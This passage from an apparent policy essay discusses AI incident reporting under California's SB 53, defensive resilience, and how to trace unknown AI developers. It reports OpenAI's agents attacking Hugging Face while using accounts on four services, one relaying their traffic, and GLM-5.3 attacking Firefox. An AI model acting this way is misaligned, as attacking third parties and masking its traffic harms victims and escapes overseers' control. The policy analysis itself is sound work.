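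Resilience is expensive and takes years to build. Hospitals run old software, and an attacker can order DNA from whichever supplier doesn't screen. Defenders can also be too slow even when a fix exists, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. But the same spending protects against human criminals and natural epidemics, so it's worthwhile even if AI methods never change. No other item on the list can be justified to the same extent without a forecast about AI.

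Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make the broader case for starting with reports. They argue that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait, so they should first collect evidence that improves the next law. They accept that SB 53 must be only the beginning, and that the state needs better ways to check what companies tell it and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of the contributors have since joined OpenAI, Anthropic or the state office that receives the reports.

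### Finding developers nobody knows about

Incident reporting by developers works only when the developer is known. In July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions but couldn't identify its attacker. It found out only because OpenAI noticed that its own agents were responsible and said so. A criminal group would have kept quiet, and a careless team of five might never have noticed what its agents had done.

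A few measures would help without a return to compute thresholds. California's reporting system will also accept reports from the public, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so a victim could report an attack by an unknown system if lawmakers widened the definition. Investigators could then compare reports from many victims and trace the accounts and servers the attacker used. OpenAI's agents used accounts on four other services, including one that relayed their traffic. A service that had verified its customers could have told the police whose account it was. Records of who rents chips would help in the same way.

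All of these tools identify a developer only after something has gone wrong. Whistleblowers and security services might find one sooner, but neither is likely to notice five people with ten chips, and a system that never ran on a rented server would leave few records to search. Protection against such a developer depends almost entirely on how well the targets can defend themselves.
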